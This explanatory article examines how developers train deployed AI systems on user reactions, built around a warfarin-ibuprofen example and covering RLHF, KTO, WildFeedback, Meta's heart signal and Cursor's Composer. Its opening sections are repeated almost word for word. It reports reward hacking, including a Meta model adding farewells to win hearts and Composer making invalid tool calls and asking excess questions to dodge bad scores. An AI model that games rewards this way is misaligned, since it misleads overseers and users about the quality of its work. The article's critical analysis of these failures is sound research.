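# Training deployed AI systems on user feedback when users cannot know the correct answer

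## Learning from users after release, and what it assumes

Training on user feedback means changing a deployed AI system according to how people react to its output. Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether they can add ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot confidently answers that the two are fine together at normal doses, explains why, and wishes them a quick recovery. The answer is wrong because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, but the person asked because they did not know this. They find the reply clear and kind, and they click the thumbs-up. If the developer trains on that click, the next version of the chatbot becomes slightly more likely to give other users the same advice.

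User feedback is any reaction of a real user to a deployed system's output that a developer uses to judge or retrain the system. Explicit feedback is a reaction given as a judgment, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a written correction. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer interprets as a judgment, such as keeping an edit, rephrasing a question or leaving. If the person with the sore back had closed the window, a developer could have taken that for satisfaction, which would have been as misleading as the click. The boundary between explicit and implicit feedback is not entirely clear in the literature. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) counts a rephrased question as explicit because it appears in the text of the conversation. But it belongs with implicit feedback, because the user has not stated a judgment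 and somebody has to infer one.

### Training before release

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, which OpenAI calls "a broad set of ideal responses" (quoted by Willison in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). Next, the developer usually applies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards responses that people prefer.

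In the standard form of RLHF, paid raters read several answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. The developer uses these marks to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate a response. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model extends a limited number of human opinions, including the raters' mistakes, to questions that no rater saw.

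Developers can train a model on user feedback in the same way, with a thumbs-up in place of a paid rater's mark. Paid raters have written instructions and time set aside for each answer, and the instructions can require them to look up a drug interaction before approving advice about it. Users react in passing, without instructions, so their thumbs-up may mean that the answer was right or only that it was pleasant to read. Paid raters make mistakes too, and most of them know no pharmacology, but a developer can hire some who do. It can't choose which users ask about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, and most of those who ask don't know the answer.

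### What a rating has to indicate

Training on ratings rests on one assumption: a higher rating must indicate a better answer on the questions where the developer uses the rating. Write R(x, y) for the average rating that users give to answer y on question x, and Q(x, y) for how good that answer really is. The assumption is that for every question x in the training data, and any two answers a and b to it,

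R(x, a) > R(x, b) implies Q(x, a) > Q(x, b).

Learning from user ratings requires the average rating to rank the answers correctly, so individual users can misclick or be in a bad mood. The ranking also has to be correct for the particular questions being rated. Ratings that pick out the better recipe or joke don't show that users can pick out the better answer about drug interactions, even if the same users rate both.

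Whether the assumption holds depends a great deal on what Q means, and on what the user can find out about it before reacting.

On a question of taste, such as the tone of a letter to a landlord or the choice between two names for a bakery, the user's preference determines the right answer for that user, and no expert can overrule it. But the preference may hold for only one person. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. They had a model judge whether each complaint in a set from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of these judgments agreed with 86.1% of them. So roughly half of the complaints expressed one person's wishes,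 and a developer who trained a general model on them would be applying those wishes to every user.

A checkable answer is one whose correctness the user can test before giving feedback. A spreadsheet formula either adds up the column or does not, and a suggested fix for a silent printer either makes it print or leaves it silent. The user needs no expertise to see the result. (They may not bother to look, of course, and what users do in practice is a separate matter from what they could do.)

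An uncheckable answer is one whose correctness the user cannot test when giving feedback. Some of these answers are later shown to be right or wrong. A tax office may reject a deduction eight months after a chatbot recommended it, or a roof repair may fail in its first winter, long after the user rated the instructions. A developer could in principle wait for these outcomes. For other answers, the user never learns the truth. Someone who takes a supplement to protect their heart will not find out what would have happened without it, and someone who sends a letter translated into a language they cannot read may never hear that a sentence was insulting.

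The warfarin question can fall on either side of that last distinction. If the person bleeds and a doctor traces the cause, they learn that the advice was bad. If they come to no harm, they learn nothing, or they conclude that the advice was sound and recommend the chatbot to a friend. The kind of question also depends on who is asking, since a pharmacist could have checked the answer immediately. A single reply often mixes the kinds. The kindly tone of the reply about ibuprofen was a matter of taste, which the person could judge well, but their one thumbs-up covered both the tone and the dangerous part.

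Usage data give only a rough idea of how often users cannot check an answer. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical guidance, information seeking and writing together account for nearly 80% of conversations. According to a United Nations University summary of the study, 49% of messages ask for advice or information, 40% request a task such as drafting a document, and 11% express something without expecting action. Some answers, such as a shop's opening hours, are easy to verify, but people seldom ask for information they already have. Asking messages also get consistently higher quality ratings than other messages, both from an automatic satisfaction classifier and from users directly, according to a sentence from the study quoted in National Review. ChatGPT may be better at answering questions than at doing tasks, or users may notice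 errors more easily in a document they have to work with than in advice. The ratings alone cannot separate these explanations.

### Why developers want the data

There is still a good case for learning from users, partly because they bring their own questions, in the proportions in which those questions actually arise. In *BlenderBot 3*, a report on a chatbot that Meta opened to the public, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that careful instructions to paid workers can produce good labels. But they argue that the instructions also determine what the data is about, which is unlikely to match what users want, and that what users want keeps changing.

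Users also supply a great deal of data at almost no cost. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback from the public BlenderBot 3 website. In the part of the data analysed, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users liked only about 2.3% of the bot's messages and disliked about as many, but even these low rates would give a developer with millions of users plenty of feedback.

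Users also react to replies in their ordinary messages, without being asked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) read a sample from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Of the 223 conversations that remained after filtering, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in all. Only nine instances were praise. In the rest, users repeated or rephrased their request (37 times), asked for clarification (24 times), or pointed out a mistake, with or without correcting it. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on replies that users had praised, and a human annotator preferred the results to the untuned originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The originals were a weak baseline because they had only been pretrained, and much of the gain might have come from fine-tuning on any decent set of conversations.

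The best argument for user feedback, I think the literature suggests, is knowledge that no outside rater has.

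## Learning from users after release, and what it assumes

Training on user feedback means changing a deployed AI system according to how people react to its output. Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether they can add ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot says the two are fine together at normal doses, confidently explains why, and wishes the person a quick recovery. The answer is wrong because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The person doesn't know this, which is why they asked. They find the reply clear and kind, and they click the thumbs-up. If the developer trains on that click, the next version of the chatbot becomes a little more likely to give others the same advice.

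User feedback is any reaction of a real user to a deployed system's output that a developer uses to judge or retrain the system. Explicit feedback is a reaction that the user gives as a judgment, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a written correction. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer reads as a judgment, such as keeping an edit, rephrasing a question or leaving. If the person with the sore back had closed the window instead, a developer could have taken that for satisfaction and been misled just as much as by the click. The literature draws the line between the two kinds slightly differently from paper to paper. A rephrased question belongs with implicit feedback, because the user has not stated a judgment and somebody has to infer one, but Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, count it as an explicit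 cue because it appears in the text of the conversation.

### Training before release

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, which OpenAI calls "a broad set of ideal responses" (quoted by Willison in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards responses that people prefer.

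In the standard form of RLHF, paid raters read several answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they like better. The developer uses these marks to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate a response. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model extends a limited number of human opinions, including the raters' mistakes, to questions that no rater saw.

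Developers can train on user feedback in the same way, with a thumbs-up in place of a paid rater's mark. But a paid rater has written instructions and time set aside for each answer, and the instructions can require looking up a drug interaction before approving advice about it. A user has no instructions and reacts in passing, and their thumbs-up may mean that the answer was right or only that it was pleasant to read. Paid raters make mistakes too, and most of them know no pharmacology, but a developer can hire some who do. The developer can't choose which users ask about taking warfarin with ibuprofen, and most people who ask don't know the answer.

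### What a rating has to indicate

Training on ratings rests on one assumption: a higher rating must indicate a better answer on the questions where the developer uses the rating. Write R(x, y) for the average rating that users give to answer y on question x, and Q(x, y) for how good that answer really is. The assumption is that for every question x in the training data, and any two answers a and b to it,

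R(x, a) > R(x, b) implies Q(x, a) > Q(x, b).

Learning from user feedback assumes that ratings rank the answers correctly on average, so individual users can misclick or be in a bad mood. But the ranking has to be correct for the particular questions being asked, which is easy to overlook. Ratings that identify the better recipe or joke may not identify the better answer about drug interactions, even if the same users supply both. Whether the assumption holds depends greatly on what "better" means for the question and on what the user can find out before reacting.

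On a question of taste, such as the tone of a letter to a landlord or the choice between two names for a bakery, the user's preference determines the right answer. If the user likes the warmer letter, it is the better one for that user, and no expert can overrule them. But a preference may hold for only one person. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. They had a model judge whether complaints from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these judgments and found 86.1% of them correct. Training a general model on complaints that should not apply to everyone would teach it to impose some users' preferences on others.

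A checkable answer is one whose correctness the user can test before giving feedback. A spreadsheet formula either adds up the column or does not, and a suggested fix for a silent printer either makes it print or leaves it silent. The user needs no expertise to see the result. (They may not bother to look, of course.)

An answer is uncheckable if the user cannot test whether it is correct when giving feedback. Sometimes the user finds out later. A tax office may reject a deduction eight months after a chatbot recommended it, or a roof repair may fail in its first winter, long after the user rated the instructions. A developer could in principle wait for these outcomes. In other cases the user never finds out. Someone who takes a supplement to protect their heart will not learn what would have happened without it, and someone who sends a letter translated into a language they cannot read may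 never hear that a sentence in it was insulting.

The warfarin question can fall on either side of the last distinction. If the person bleeds and a doctor traces the cause, they learn that the advice was bad. If they come to no harm, they learn nothing or conclude that the advice was sound. The kind of question also depends on who is asking, since a pharmacist could have checked the answer on the spot. A single reply often mixes the kinds. The person could judge the reply's friendly tone well, since that was a matter of taste, but their one thumbs-up also covered the dangerous advice.

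Much real use of AI systems involves people asking about things they do not know. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing together account for nearly 80% of conversations. According to a summary by UNU, the United Nations University, 49% of messages ask for advice or information, 40% request a task such as drafting a document, and 11% express something without expecting action. People can still easily check some answers they did not know, such as a shop's opening hours. The study, as quoted in National Review, also found that messages asking for advice or information consistently rate higher for quality, both by an automatic satisfaction classifier and by direct user feedback. ChatGPT may be better at answering questions than at doing tasks, or people may notice errors more easily in a document they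 have to work with than in advice. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the ratings alone.

### Why developers want the data

There is still a good case for learning from users, first because they ask their own questions, in the proportions that arise in real use. In *BlenderBot 3*, a report on a chatbot that Meta opened to the public, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) grant that careful instructions to paid workers can produce good labels. But they object that the instructions also determine what the data is about, which is unlikely to match what users want, especially since that keeps changing.

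Users also supply a great deal of data at little cost. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback from the public website for BlenderBot 3. In the part of the data that was analysed, 31% of users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They liked only about 2.3% of the bot's messages and disliked about as many, but a developer with millions of users would still collect enough feedback at that rate.

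Users also give feedback unprompted, in what they write to the chatbot. In a 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues read a sample from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. After filtering, 223 conversations remained, and 77 of them contained a total of 101 instances of feedback. Only nine instances were praise. In 37, users repeated or rephrased their request, in 24 they asked for clarification, and in the rest they pointed out a mistake. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on examples of positive feedback, and a human annotator preferred the results to the untuned originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The originals were a weak baseline because they had only been pretrained, and a good part of the gain might have come from fine-tuning on any decent set of conversations.

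The strongest argument for learning from users is that they know things about their own needs that no outside rater does. In the 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two models revise replies that real users had complained about, once with the complaint in view and once without it. The larger model addressed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it, and the smaller model in 26% and 53%. So the complaints gave the models information that they had not worked out on their own.

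However, this evidence has a gap that matters for cases like the warfarin question. On the real conversations, a judge model decided whether the revision had addressed the user's complaint, so a revision that followed a mistaken complaint would also have counted as a success. Human annotators agreed only weakly with that judge (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In a cleaner test with deliberately planted errors, agreement was good (0.81) and complaints helped again. But the model that planted each error also wrote the complaint about it, so the simulated user always knew what was wrong.

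### From small talk to production

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a small-talk bot that estimated from its partner's replies whether the partner was satisfied. When the partner seemed satisfied, the developers kept the partner's lines as examples for the bot to imitate. Otherwise, the bot apologised and asked "What should I have said instead?", and was later trained to predict the answers. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues at Meta (2022) let paid crowdworkers pick tasks for chatbots that could search the internet, and compared several kinds of feedback. For one of these bots, good-or-bad ratings alone raised the share of good responses from 33.2% to 37.8%, and adding detail about which step of the search had failed raised it to 47.0%. BlenderBot 3 was released to the public the same year, with a plan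 to retrain it in large batches instead of continuously. In 2023, Xu and colleagues reported that evaluators rated 94.4% of its successor's responses as good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. By 2025, companies were using this kind of training in products with a mass audience. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, and it later explained that its April 25 update had added them as a further reward signal. Meta and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have also trained production systems on what users do.

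Much of the early evidence comes from conversations in which users could judge the replies themselves, because what makes good small talk is mostly a matter of taste. In Hancock's experiment, crowdworkers were asked to chat naturally, and the bot was tested on whether it could pick, from 20 candidates, the reply a human had actually given. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, adding examples from the bot's own conversations raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. With 131,000 ordinary examples, the gain was only 1.6 points, from 44.7% to 46.3%.

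Even in small talk, satisfaction was a poor guide to which of its own replies the bot should imitate. When Hancock and colleagues added about 32,000 bot replies with good estimated satisfaction scores to the larger training set, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 40.4%. Adding unfiltered bot replies gave 39.0%, so the filter hardly helped. Developers can detect complaints far more reliably than successes. The researchers tried and failed to identify very good replies. Their explanation is that unhappy users tend to express one of a few common ideas, such as confusion, whereas the conversation after a very good reply looks like any other.

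In the BlenderBot 3 data, independent crowdworkers rated 89.7% of the replies that users had liked as good, compared with 82.5% of the replies that drew no reaction. But the crowdworkers could fault a message only for being inappropriate, off topic, nonsensical or repetitive, or for ignoring the previous turn. They had no category for factual error, so a fluent falsehood about medicines would have passed with both users and crowdworkers, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation that the reply was good.

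Xu and colleagues at Meta warned in 2022 that users in a public deployment could teach a model misinformation, though they were thinking of noisy or hostile users more than grateful ones who are wrong. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, states more generally that a user's reaction carries no information the user did not have. Kongsilp also points out that the earlier work the paper cites on learning after deployment does not separate what a user can verify from what the user says.

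A user's confirmation is still easy to confuse with a verified outcome, which is a record of whether the answer or action was right, obtained independently of the user's opinion. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn from feedback after each task, gives a customer confirming that a problem is resolved and a downstream check passing as real-world examples of the same grade of signal, but only the check is a verified outcome. The difference matters little for a refund that the customer can see in their bank account. It matters more when the user cannot tell whether the answer was right. The person with the sore back, for example, would also have confirmed that their problem was resolved.

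## How reactions are turned into training

A developer trains on user feedback in a loop. The product logs an exchange, and the developer chooses which of the user's later actions to treat as reactions to it. Software links each reaction to a particular response and converts the reaction into a score or a training example. The developer then updates the model, tests it and releases it, and conversations with the new version supply the data for the next round.

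### From a conversation to a labelled example

A log must include the conversation as well as the response, because the same sentence can be a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its general chatbot, Meta AI, on heart reactions. Each example contains up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message, the response and a label. Developers also choose which logged data to use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its developers filtered conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, made sure at least 10% of the samples were first turns, and limited each character to 3% of the samples.

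The choice of signal matters more. Han and colleagues wanted one that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction, though they admit that the choice often begins with "vibes". To check the correlation, they looked at which new users were still active in their second week. Users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Neither the criteria nor the check depends on whether users could tell a right answer from a wrong one, and a person who got bad advice and never noticed is as likely to come back as one who got good advice.

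Implicit feedback is more abundant but harder to interpret. One of Nie and colleagues' signals was whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. That is a reasonable sign of enjoyment in a chat with a fictional character, but someone asking about a tax form may write again because the reply confused them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) explores mouse movements and eye tracking as feedback and reports that response length strongly influences both.

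Developers must also decide how to label responses that get no reaction. Han and colleagues labelled every response with a heart as 1 and every response without one as 0. Only about 0.1% of responses get a heart, so the zeros include answers that users disliked, answers they liked but did not mark, and answers they never finished reading.

### Fine-tuning on approved responses

The simplest update trains the model to reproduce only the responses that users approved of. Training raises the probability of each word in an approved response, given the conversation and the words before it, so a thank-you for the warfarin reply would reinforce its false claim as much as its friendly tone.

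Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained their small models this way in 2024. They could not read a million conversations, so they had a language model search for feedback. In a sample they had annotated by hand, the model found 58 of the 101 instances of feedback and marked another 76 passages that did not match their annotation. Across the whole collection, it extracted 173,859 instances, about fifteen negative for every positive. The main experiment used 8,448 positive examples and no negative ones.

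Fine-tuning also copies whatever quality the logged responses have. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on logged ChatGPT replies, whether or not users had liked them, as a check on a different method. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge model compares answers, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of the replies came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

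### Learning from single good-or-bad labels

A developer who wants to use the complaints too needs a method that can push the model away from a response. Many such methods learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains the language model on pairs without a separate reward model. But users normally see one response at a time, so their reactions do not come in pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method that needs only a good-or-bad label on a single response. (The K and T stand for Kahneman and Tversky, whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired it.)

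Write π_ref(y | x) for the probability that the starting model gives to response y in conversation x, and π_θ(y | x) for the probability under the model in training, where θ stands for its adjustable weights. KTO uses the log ratio

d(x, y) = log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Each labelled response then gets a value v:

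v(x, y) = λ_D σ(β(d(x, y) − z)) if the label is good,

v(x, y) = λ_U σ(β(z − d(x, y))) if the label is bad.

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The baseline z estimates how far training has moved the model on average. The constant β controls how quickly the value levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable examples. Training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is the example's weight. This makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely, compared with the baseline. A crude change that raises d for approved responses tends to raise z as well, so it gains little.

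The weights let developers train on unbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the good examples be 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With fifteen complaints for every approval, as in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, each approval would count 15 to 22.5 times as much as a complaint. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples and adjusted the weights to compensate, their method still outperformed DPO on a model with 7 billion parameters. Giving approvals more weight would also multiply the influence of each mistaken one.

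KTO has some protection against bad labels. As d − z becomes very large in either direction, the example's effect on the model shrinks towards zero. So if a user approves of a response that the rest of the training has made very unlikely, the approval has almost no effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that such labels may often be mistakes. This helps with misclicks but not with a wrong answer that most users like, because those approvals agree with one another. The experiments were very unlikely to reveal that problem, since most of the labels came from existing preference datasets that the researchers had split into single judgments.

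### A reward model followed by reinforcement learning

When each label is a simple yes or no, the reward model is a binary classifier. Nie and colleagues give its training loss, known as cross-entropy:

L = −[s log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u(x, y)))].

The label s is 1 if the user gave the reaction and 0 if not. The reward model takes conversation x and response y and produces a number u(x, y), which σ turns into a predicted probability of the reaction. If the model predicts 0.9 and the user reacts, the loss is about 0.11. If the user does not react, it is about 2.3, so confident wrong predictions are penalized most. The average loss over many examples is lowest when the predicted probability equals the real frequency of the reaction. A perfect reward model of this kind would therefore predict exactly how often users react to a response with a heart or a thumbs-up, and whether the response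 was true would affect the prediction only as far as it affects users' reactions.

Some developers use such a model only to choose among candidate responses. In their 2022 study with crowdworkers, Xu and colleagues had the chatbot produce several candidates and picked the one with the highest predicted satisfaction, which leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the score changes the model's weights, and training seeks to maximise

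E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

The first term is the expected reward. E means an average over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the current model writes, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which equals the average of the log ratio d(x, y) over responses that the current model writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they drift apart. The constant β sets the price of drifting. (KTO's β has a similar effect in practice, and its baseline z is an estimate of this same divergence.)

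The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies it at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the penalty's weight, β, is 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models, which are harder to exploit. At 0.05, a response that is twice as likely as it was under the starting model needs about 0.035 points of extra reward to offset the penalty.

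The penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, so it does not protect against mistakes that the starting model already makes often. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales, which makes a wrong answer with a high predicted rating more common.

### Learning from the wording of the next message

A developer can learn more from a message such as "shorter, please, and in euros" than from a thumbs-down, because the message shows what displeased the user and not just that something did. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned such messages into preference pairs. They used GPT-4 to label satisfaction and dissatisfaction in 148,715 conversations with ChatGPT, with nine criteria for each. GPT-4's labels agreed moderately well with human annotators' labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction),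 about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in only 5,447.

For each complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted. In the main version of the dataset, the response the user had complained about became the rejected half of a pair, and GPT-4 wrote the preferred half using the summary as instructions. This produced 20,281 pairs. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on the preferred responses and then trained them on the pairs with DPO. One of the models, Phi 3, improved from 24.3% to 34.9% on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length.

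To test how much of the gain came from user feedback, the researchers also trained the same models on control data without it. This consisted of about 20,000 prompts from another dataset, for which GPT-4 both wrote and chose the answers. Phi 3 reached 32.5% with the control data, so most of its gain probably came from imitating GPT-4. Qwen 2 scored slightly higher with the control data (40.6%) than with the user feedback (39.4%). When each small model wrote its own answers instead, the versions trained on user feedback scored 1.3 to 4.3 points higher than the controls, which is better evidence that the complaints helped.

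Shi and colleagues told GPT-4 that its responses should be safe and used a moderation tool to filter some conversations. They did not check whether the users' complaints were correct. If a user insists that a correct answer is false, that answer can end up as the rejected half of a pair. Factual errors were among the most common reasons for dissatisfaction, so such cases may not be rare, though nobody counted them.

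Kleine Buening and colleagues do without the pairs. Their method, a form of self-distillation (training a model to imitate its own output under better conditions), starts from the fact that a model can often repair its answer once it has read the user's objection. They take the logged response y and compute the probability of each token twice, once with only the conversation x and once with the user's next message o in view as well. The training signal for token number i is

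A_i = log [π_θ(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i)],

where y_<i stands for the tokens before it. Tokens that look better in the light of the user's message get a positive value, and training makes them more likely. Tokens that look worse get a negative value. In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet" and objects that they wanted only the one word. The signal then falls on the surplus words and spares the "YES".

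The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 14,000 real conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected because they contained feedback. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. With the same number of unselected conversations, the AlpacaEval gain was only 1.4 points, and the score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. The training signal was close to zero when the user's next message was unrelated to the response, as when a user asks for an email and then for a multiplication.

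In this method, the model produces the correction itself after reading the user's message with an instruction to let that message guide its answer. A false objection therefore does damage if the model accepts it. If the person with the sore back had written "great, I'll take two tonight", the model would probably have rated its dangerous advice more highly after reading that, and training would have reinforced the advice. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot tell benign signals from adversarial ones, and suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the instruction.

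### Meta's heart reactions

Meta's system takes a signal from users through the whole loop. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a response to leave a heart, which Han and colleagues call implicit feedback, though it is explicit. The team built a training set of one million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Only 0.1% of responses naturally get a heart, so it takes around 100 million responses to collect that many. The team then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict hearts, using the cross-entropy loss. Given one response with a heart and one without, both from later conversations, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

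The team then trained three versions of a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four candidates and training favoured the best one. A KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

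| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are relative to a tiny base, so a 28% increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 responses instead of 100. The 9.7% gain is only just statistically significant (p = 0.034), and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many, so the true uncertainty is larger.

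Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the model gained up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety. That is generous, because the version that gained 28% also lost 16% of its helpfulness score and broke safety rules somewhat more often. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model, so nobody knows how much worse those answers were for users. But the score fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and the researchers regard some such trade-off as unavoidable.

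Most visibly, responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The biggest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The model also learned to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version could answer a series of meaningless messages with repeated farewells. This is reward hacking, since the farewells raised the score without improving the answers. The team limited it by giving hearts a lower weight, and proposed that future systems count predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

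In an appendix, Han and colleagues report reading through responses that had received hearts and finding encouraging messages, farewells, and factual answers that users "perceived as correct". The reward model trained on those hearts appeared to be poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, which is the important result for questions that users cannot answer themselves. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people seldom leave a heart on a refusal, and filtering the training data hardly helped.

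One would expect this from the loss function. If users leave hearts on confident false answers about as often as on confident true ones, the classifier cannot learn to tell them apart. The A/B test cannot reveal the problem either, because it counts the same hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Han and colleagues propose using the score to block releases that would please users less, but only together with separate checks, including one for factuality. If a product relied on hearts alone, a version that made more confident mistakes could pass both the score check and the A/B test.

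Nie and colleagues gave user signals a smaller role in training Meta's characters. They found the signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so they based the main reward on the preferences of trained annotators. They kept only two of the user signals they tried, predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up, and used them to pick examples for fine-tuning. They call the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. Their products still aimed at engagement, and in week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new models beat the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth.

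### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on how programmers respond to its work. This is a more favourable case for user feedback, because programmers can check much of what the agent gives them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the updated model, including on its own benchmark, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

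The five-hour cycle means that nearly all the data comes from the version that the company is about to update. Feedback on an older version may concern things that the current one no longer does, so training on it adds noise and makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with this short cycle, Jackson and colleagues find the signal noisy and need large batches to make progress.

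In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, published without sample sizes, error margins or starting rates, and the company does not say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. An edit that stays in the code is also weaker evidence than a verified outcome, because programmers keep code with bugs they have not noticed.

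Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the requests it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer never received a negative reward for a task on which it had made one. It therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

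The other trick was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so Composer could avoid losing points for bad code by writing none. It began to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage excessive ones, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function.

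Assistants that offer help unasked can develop the same fault. The system in *Deep Personalization* (2026) watches what a user does on a computer and decides when to make a suggestion. If it learned only from accepted and rejected suggestions, it could avoid rejection by staying silent, which would also leave it less feedback to learn from. The developers therefore also check the user's later behaviour for moments when help would have been useful, and count the system's silence at those moments as a mistake. They concede that these moments are possible opportunities to help more than confirmed wishes for help.

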